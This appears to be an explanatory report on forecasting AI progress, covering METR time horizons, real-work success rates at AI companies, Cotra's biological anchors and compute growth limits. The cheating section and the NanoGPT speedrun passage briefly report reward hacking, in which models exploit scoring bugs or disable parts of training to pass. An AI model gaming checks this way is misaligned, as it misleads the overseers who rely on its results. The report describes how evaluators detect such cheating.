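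Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that it does. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

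The leading models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so a modest improvement in ability could produce a large increase in their horizons, which makes the growth in those years less impressive. The growth since then is more impressive because it has not slowed on the harder stretch, where the horizon has risen from under an hour to a working week.

### Cheating and other problems in the runs

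An AI agent can get credit for a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the program that checks the result. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, other language models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR also removes or rewrites tasks that are easy to cheat on.

If reviewers miss a case of cheating, it counts as a success and raises the model's measured horizon. Counting every detected case as a failure can lower the horizon too far, because some models that cheated could have done the task without cheating. Either error matters most for the newest models, whose horizons depend on a few long tasks.

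The software around a model also affects its results. When METR moved to a new testing system, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better on the old one, although this explained only a small part of the changes in version 1.1. Statistical mistakes can change the results too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the group corrected an error in how it constrained the fitted curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The post warns that modelling choices matter more as the tasks become too easy.

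### Exponential growth or something else?

The straight line of Epoch AI's index and the steep upward curve of METR's horizons are largely the same trend on different scales. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, about every 3.7 months. Both figures closely match METR's recent estimates. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both scales rely heavily on programming tasks with checkable answers, and Naam's main complaint is that AI does far worse on real work inside AI companies.

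The length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, grew by more hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than in all the progress before it. That increase was a little over one doubling, out of about 14 since GPT-2, which could manage only tasks that take people two seconds.

METR's 2025 paper used an exponential curve because it fitted the results for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date. METR didn't use an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of where it levels off.

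That comparison ended before most of the recent acceleration. A single exponential with a seven-month doubling time no longer fits the newest models well, and the shorter doubling times since 2023 have at least two explanations. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, argued that AI companies were getting a temporary boost from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The post predicted that this expansion would slow once the training took up a large share of the companies' computing budgets, and that the seven-month rate would return in 2026 or 2027. Even a temporary boost would leave a lasting gain, because two years at 3.5 months per doubling instead of seven produce horizons about ten times as long.

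A reader of that post pointed out that growth in the 80% horizon seemed to have slowed already after o3, and that Opus 4.6's jump at 50% barely appeared at 80%. Some of the jump was probably noise. But METR's estimate of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign that the 50% trend has slowed.

The other explanation is that growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, then all future doublings together take

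3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months

and the horizon would become infinite within three years. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach about 1,000 times its current length in the same period. Yet after the first year the two horizons would differ by only about 40%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's reading for Mythos Preview.

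## Do the trends hold outside the tests?

METR's horizons and doubling times come from self-contained tasks that a computer can score, but much paid work is neither self-contained nor easy for a computer to score. As Lee points out, a task at work is often tied to other tasks and other people, its goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. If AI is improving more slowly at such work than on tests, a forecast that extends the test trend will give dates that are too early.

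When Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, they wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". In a blog post on the paper, METR added that the models of the time couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

### What METR's tasks leave out

The paper lists five differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the AI changes them.

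Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 factors and gave a "messiness" score to every task that takes a person at least a minute. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

The 30% figure is a good reason for caution about the models of early 2025, because it shows that messy tasks are harder for AI. But a forecast also depends on whether AI is improving as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, and one success rate can't show that.

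Witkin's other main objection is to the human times. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the range from a minute to several hours, METR used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It found the engineers who attempted them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin also objects that METR paid the engineers by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

The bonuses partly offset this incentive. An engineer who completed a task received half the hourly rate times the average time for that task, and the fastest engineer received the full rate times that average. At $75 an hour, the fastest engineer on a task that takes four hours on average earns a $300 bonus, while an extra hour of slow work earns $75. Only engineers with a chance of being fastest therefore had good reason to hurry.

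A small, unusual sample and a flawed pay scheme could make all the horizons too long or too short. But ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time.

Leaked answers are a more serious problem for estimating the growth rate. About a third of the tasks in the collection that METR drew on have public solutions, and newer models have had more opportunity to train on them than older ones, so memorisation could make progress look faster than it was. It probably doesn't explain most of the measured growth, because METR has since changed many of the tasks and the separate WeirdML benchmark shows a similar trend.

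In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis reject measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Counting the words in a longer passage takes more time but no new skill, and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah" while Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon. They suggest that one reasonable set of tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another a horizon of 20 minutes. The large differences between METR's horizons and WeirdML's support their point that the length of the horizon depends on the tasks chosen. But they also conclude that the graph is no use for prediction, which goes too far, because METR's measured horizon has since risen at least as fast as the 2025 trend implied.

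### Tests of judgement

According to Newsroom America, METR reported in November 2026 on how AI models did at two kinds of task that depend on judgement. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers do as part of their daily work. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

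METR had already used a similar test, possibly the same one, in September. METR (2026) lists Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings, among the five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers can measure a vague skill by comparing a model's scores with the ratings, but the measure is only as good as the raters' judgement.

Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR describes newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would want to use. Two verbal grades a year apart show the direction of change but aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

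A plausible reason for slower progress here is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check the value of a new research direction, which may take months to become clear. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also reports that the answer is no in early results on InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test.

### Records from inside the companies

AI companies can observe how well agents do real work for their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and sorted the requests by how long a person would probably need to complete them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

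OpenAI's November update reports how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 35% of requests to launch them, and at 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a rate of 29% for building environments in which to train and evaluate models, which is close to the evaluation design that METR tested.

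An agent that often fails alone can still be very useful to someone who corrects it. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so OpenAI's claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks done alone. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

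Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. It covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

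For comparison, Naam converts the models' scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, counting five points as one doubling. This extrapolation gives roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times the Google figure. The latest measured 80% horizon Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, though Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company.

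Part of the gap comes from the way task lengths are defined. METR counts how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. OpenAI estimates how long each request would take a person, and a researcher who already knows the code would need less time. Naam notes that familiarity can make an expert up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume that kind of expert, a tenfold correction reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. But ten is the upper end of the range, and a threefold correction would leave gaps of 11 and 14.

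The two sources also select tasks differently. METR gives every model the same set, whereas OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate, and the company warns that changes in what they choose may explain some of the improvement. Such changes could also make the improvement look smaller. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 40% to 80% on easy requests and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If half of the requests are easy throughout, overall success rises from 25% to 55%. If researchers grow more ambitious and only a quarter of requests are easy by the end, it rises to 42.5%, even though the agents have improved by the same amount.

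Scoring is another difference. OpenAI's September analysis left out requests with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the success rate if most of them were failures. Impossible requests lower the success rate, and they matter most at high success rates. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This alone would shorten the 80% horizon to about a third of its length, given the slope of the curve that fits OpenAI's October figures. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but its size is uncertain.

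### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. If so, the widening matters more to a forecast than the size of the gap.

The published success rates allow a rough check with METR's formula. Take 2.83 and 5.66 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. They are one doubling apart, so the slope for October is

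β = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.46

and the two horizons are

h₅₀ = 2.83 hours × 2^(−0.16/0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours

h₈₀ = 2.83 hours × 2^(−1.55/0.46) ≈ 16 minutes

The same calculation for March gives a slope of 0.69 and shorter horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

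The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, though this is partly a coincidence because Naam's includes an adjustment. At 50% success, progress on OpenAI's real work was only somewhat slower than METR's latest trend, which doubles every 3.6 months. At 80%, it was about five times slower than that trend. Agents got much better at long requests, but on this estimate the length of request they handle fairly reliably hardly changed.

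The 80% result is fragile because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes. OpenAI's data are therefore decent evidence of fast progress on real tasks at a 50% success rate, but weak evidence of how fast progress is at 80%.

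### Being right every time

A flatter curve means agents fail at some short tasks for reasons other than length. A measure that requires only 50% success largely hides these failures. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos had nearly exhausted METR's tasks at that level, but that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and even more at 95%.

Even rare errors add up in a long job. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time:

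0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

An agent that detects its mistakes can do much better, which is one reason success on long tasks can rise quickly while odd failures on easy ones persist.

### A measure in money

Pass-or-fail scores also don't show how good a result is or what it cost. METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. The measure prices human labour, running the AI and the computing power for experiments in the same currency.

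METR tried its new metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain.

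Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but found many unoriginal. Some models also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

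A computer can score the speedrun, so messy goals can't explain this result. The models had to improve something that skilled people had already optimised for nearly two years, and the easy gains were gone. METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, which may do much better. It also tested AI working alone, whereas researchers usually work with it. A controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would show how much that helps, but would be hard to organise.

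### What the gap does to a forecast

If AI is less capable at real work than on tests but improves just as fast, the forecast shifts by a fixed amount. For a gap of g and a doubling time of d,

delay = d × log₂(g)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, Naam's full figure would move a forecast based on METR's trend by only about 18 months. If familiarity explains a factor of ten, the remaining gap would move it by about six months.

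A lower growth rate would cause a far longer delay. The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, counting from October 2026. One column starts from Naam's 16 minutes and the other from the roughly nine hours that the benchmark conversion implies.

| Doubling time | Starting from about 9 hours | Starting from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | July 2029 |
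| 5 months | July 2028 | August 2030 |
| 19 months | Mid-2033 | Mid-2041 |

The starting point hardly matters if growth is fast, but it changes the date by eight years if growth is slow. The 19-month row depends on the fragile estimate from OpenAI's data, and a doubling time of eight months would move the 2041 date to the end of 2032. To narrow this range, forecasters need several years of success rates on a fixed sample of real tasks, including short ones, which no company has published.

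## How do projections of computing power produce a date?

Compute-based forecasts start with an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that meets a chosen milestone, then project when developers will have that much. The estimate indicates how far AI still has to go, while trends in test results show only how fast it is improving. Better methods let developers do more with the same compute, so the projection is usually of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

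### From running a mind to training one

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer-vision programs that did a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and projected when computers would be as powerful. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later combined similar estimates with the falling price of computing and forecast human-level AI by 2029. Both projections were based on the compute needed to run a mind. But a computer as powerful as a brain also needs the right program, which AI developers now create by training a network. Training takes far more compute than running the network for a few hours or days.

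Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Transformative AI here means AI that would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

### The anchors

Nobody knows how much compute this would take, so Cotra used reference points from biology. All the estimates assume the training methods of 2020.

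The lowest estimate is based on a human lifetime of learning. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a person takes a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, a lifetime comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. AI systems need many more examples than people do, so Cotra put the median requirement about 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP.

The highest estimate is based on evolution, which produced the human brain by trial and error. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared, that adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

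Three more anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain. It would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The compute for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the compute per second of experience and D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, or roughly how many seconds the model has to act before it is clear whether it did well. (METR's time horizon is something else, since it measures the tasks a finished model can do.) H is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for learning a new profession.

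In a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's follow-up from 2022, a reader gives the report's median for D as 22 trillion. With H at half a minute, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

and with H at five years it gives about 3.5 × 10³⁷. Cotra's own medians for these anchors run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, so uncertainty about the horizon alone covers a factor of ten million.

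The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network. If the genome were the right guide, training a model the size of a small part of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games would have cost only about $2 million, but nobody had managed it.

| Anchor | Typical training compute, with 2020 methods | Weight |
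|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long horizon (years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | Higher | 10% |

The genome and medium-horizon figures are approximations from the formula. The genome figure uses one example per parameter, and the medium-horizon figure uses a horizon of nine hours. Each anchor represents a distribution that spans many powers of ten.

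Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because companies could already afford training runs not far below 10²⁷ FLOP. If that were enough to transform the economy, one of them would probably have done so.

### From a requirement to a year

Cotra then projected how much companies would spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute required. Cotra expected compute per dollar to double about every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve at about the same rate. If even as much compute as evolution used wasn't enough, Cotra assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

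*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. More conservative inputs gave 2% by 2036 and a median of 2090, and more aggressive inputs gave 45% by 2036.

Two years later, Cotra (2022) raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, with 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The median date moved from 2050 to 2040, as reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). Cotra revised the forecast partly because progress had been surprisingly fast and training with short horizons looked more promising. Cotra also now counted less capable systems as transformative, because a system that could automate AI research would soon lead to the remaining capabilities.

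### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares the forecast with later data, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox examined a successor model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI on research, but most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's model. Both models projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Measured growth was 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold gain from algorithms.

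Both models were close on spending and on the price of computing, though they left out the trend towards longer training runs. The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year in the models but closer to 200% in reality. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. But AlexNet's performance was easy to match by then, and efficiency at the frontier improved much faster. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least studied input.

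An error in a growth rate compounds over time. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor required 10¹¹ times as much. Reaching it would take about 20 years if training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and under 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was more than 20 years away partly because spending can't grow at its early rate for decades. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives a median of 2030 instead of 2043.

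Astral Codex Ten treats this as a near miss, since correcting one or two inputs yields a date that fits current opinion, but current opinion may itself be wrong. The growth rates have been checked against data, whereas the anchors can't be checked until transformative AI arrives or clearly fails to.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had also pointed out that Cotra used a single fixed value for some important growth rates, which made the final range too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

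### The formula

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time until it is sufficient is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(compute growth × algorithmic growth)

where the gap is the effective compute needed divided by the amount available now. Suppose the gap is 1,000-fold, physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4 × 3) = 6.91 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 2.8 years

If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, the wait is

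6.91 ÷ ln(1.5 × 3) ≈ 4.6 years

A large slowdown therefore delays the projected date by less than two years, because the gap is small and the algorithms keep improving. The size of the gap affects the date much more, as Cotra's anchors show when updated with a recent model.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, five years after Cotra finished the report. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those five years, matching the run with 2020 algorithms would have taken 3⁵ = 243 times as much computing, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The table shows when the largest run would reach each anchor from that starting point.

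| Anchor | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Already passed | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 2027 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2033 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2039 |
| Evolution | 2036 | 2043 |

For the medium horizon, slower compute growth delays the date by three years. The choice among the anchors not yet reached moves the date by nine years at the faster growth rate and 15 at the slower one. Even a single anchor leaves wide uncertainty, because each tenfold increase in the compute requirement adds about 0.9 or 1.5 years, respectively.

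Developers have already trained models with more computing power than the lifetime anchor's median estimate, yet the world economy is not growing by 30% a year, which suggests that the estimate was too low.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
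| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

Multiplying the cost and price figures gives about 5.2, which matches the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth came from spending more money and the rest from better chips.

Growth at individual companies is similar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures include spending on running models for customers, so they don't show how fast training budgets are growing.

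Growth also varies from year to year around the fivefold trend. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anyone forecasting from training compute alone would have expected little progress from GPT-5.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers have records of chip sales and budgets, but they can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually pick a level of capability and estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The best-known estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, was about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a 16- to 60-fold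 fall per year. That estimate is for matching a level that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it for the first time.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho reviews the evidence and guesses that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that one of Ho's own estimates could be up to nine times too high, because it assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time.

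If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve at a rate within Ho's range, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 1.3 to 3.3 years. Faster algorithmic progress would also raise the effective compute of past training runs. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, Grok 4 would already have passed the short-horizon anchor in 2025. Either that anchor was too low or algorithms haven't improved that fast.

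*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for the second explanation. One of its checks is nanochat, a small open project from 2025 that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, at one six-hundredth of the training cost. The cost therefore fell about 2.6-fold a year, partly because computing got cheaper. But GPT-2 is a very old target, and as with AlexNet, efficiency may have improved faster at the frontier.

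### Where the gains come from

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year seems too large to be explained by the changes researchers can point to. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient.

Better training data may explain much of the difference. Developers now filter their text carefully and generate some of it with stronger models. In an early example, DistilBERT learned from a larger model's outputs and kept 97% of that model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

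Another explanation is that some innovations help more at larger scales. A paper that Ho discusses, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would be over 20,000 times as efficient. Most of the gain the paper found came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. But the researchers extrapolated across five powers of ten and didn't measure the effect of better data.

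If this is right, the two growth rates in the formula are not independent. The transformer's advantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42 between the two measurements. When training compute grows fourfold a year, that alone looks like 4^0.42 ≈ 1.8-fold annual algorithmic progress, even if nobody has a new idea. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, this part shrinks to about 1.2-fold, and total algorithmic progress in the earlier example falls from threefold to twofold. The wait for a 1,000-fold gap is then 6.3 years, rather than the 4.6 years it would be if algorithmic progress stayed threefold.

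### The falling price of a given score

Progress also makes existing abilities cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks. This cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

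The price of a newly reached score initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. One reader objected that selling below cost could also lower prices. But Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's profit margin rose from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% on its Fable model, so subsidies are unlikely to be the main cause of Anthropic's price declines.

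This 13-fold rate measures how fast the cost of running a model falls, and it already includes cheaper hardware, so it doesn't belong in the formula. It matters for milestones that depend on cost, such as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than human workers. If an AI could do a job at 100 times the cost of a person, it would match the person's cost in 1.8 years with its cost falling 13-fold a year, or in three years at 4.7-fold.

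### What scaling laws predict

Compute-based forecasts rest on a regularity known as a scaling law. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and its loss measures how bad the predictions are. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the loss L of models like their Chinchilla closely followed

L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and if the developer divides this optimally between model size and data, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss.

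Developers can use such laws to predict the loss of a large model from the losses of much smaller ones, but its abilities are harder to predict. Suppose a model has to get ten tokens in a row right to answer a question. If its accuracy on each token rises from 70% to 85% to 95%, its success rate rises from 3% to 20% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each token improves steadily. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a skill that affects one token in a million has almost no influence on it. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to run a research project.

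The law also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, and much recent progress came from this stage.

### Limits on growth

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long if the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold. So far, leading companies have taken a growing share of the supply, though most AI compute probably still goes to others. Once these companies have a large share, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on total chip production. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a 1,000-fold gap would take 3.4 years to close.

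Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom used up one-time reserves. Factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but another 1,000-fold increase would require new factories.

Large data centers take about two years to build, so the next few are already visible. The biggest today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the run uses 40% of that for nine months, Colossus 2 could complete a run of

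1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is nearly 30 times as large as Grok 4's, and the fivefold trend reaches that size in August 2027. Meta's Hyperion, which should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could complete a run 70 times as large as Grok 4's in nine months. The trend reaches that size in early 2028, so Hyperion would finish some months behind the trend.

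Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that the leading companies will reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, the computing power used for training would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies used even more chips at once.

Both power and money limit the growth of computing power. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the number of chips is on course to grow tenfold between August 2026 and the end of 2028. Unless newer chips use less power, ten times as many would need at least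 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, so 90 more gigawatts would cost about $3.4 trillion.

Five technology companies (Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft) made capital investments of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) adds that all except Microsoft now invest more than their businesses bring in and so depend on outside capital. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would rise from $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion in three years, nearly three times what the five companies now invest annually. Investors might fund that if AI earned enough, but spending can't keep growing that fast for long afterwards.

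A dollar may also buy less computing power. Dwarkesh reports that the short-term price of renting AI chips rose by more than 40% between February and July 2026, as demand outgrew supply. Companies also now use perhaps half of their compute to serve customers, which leaves less for training.

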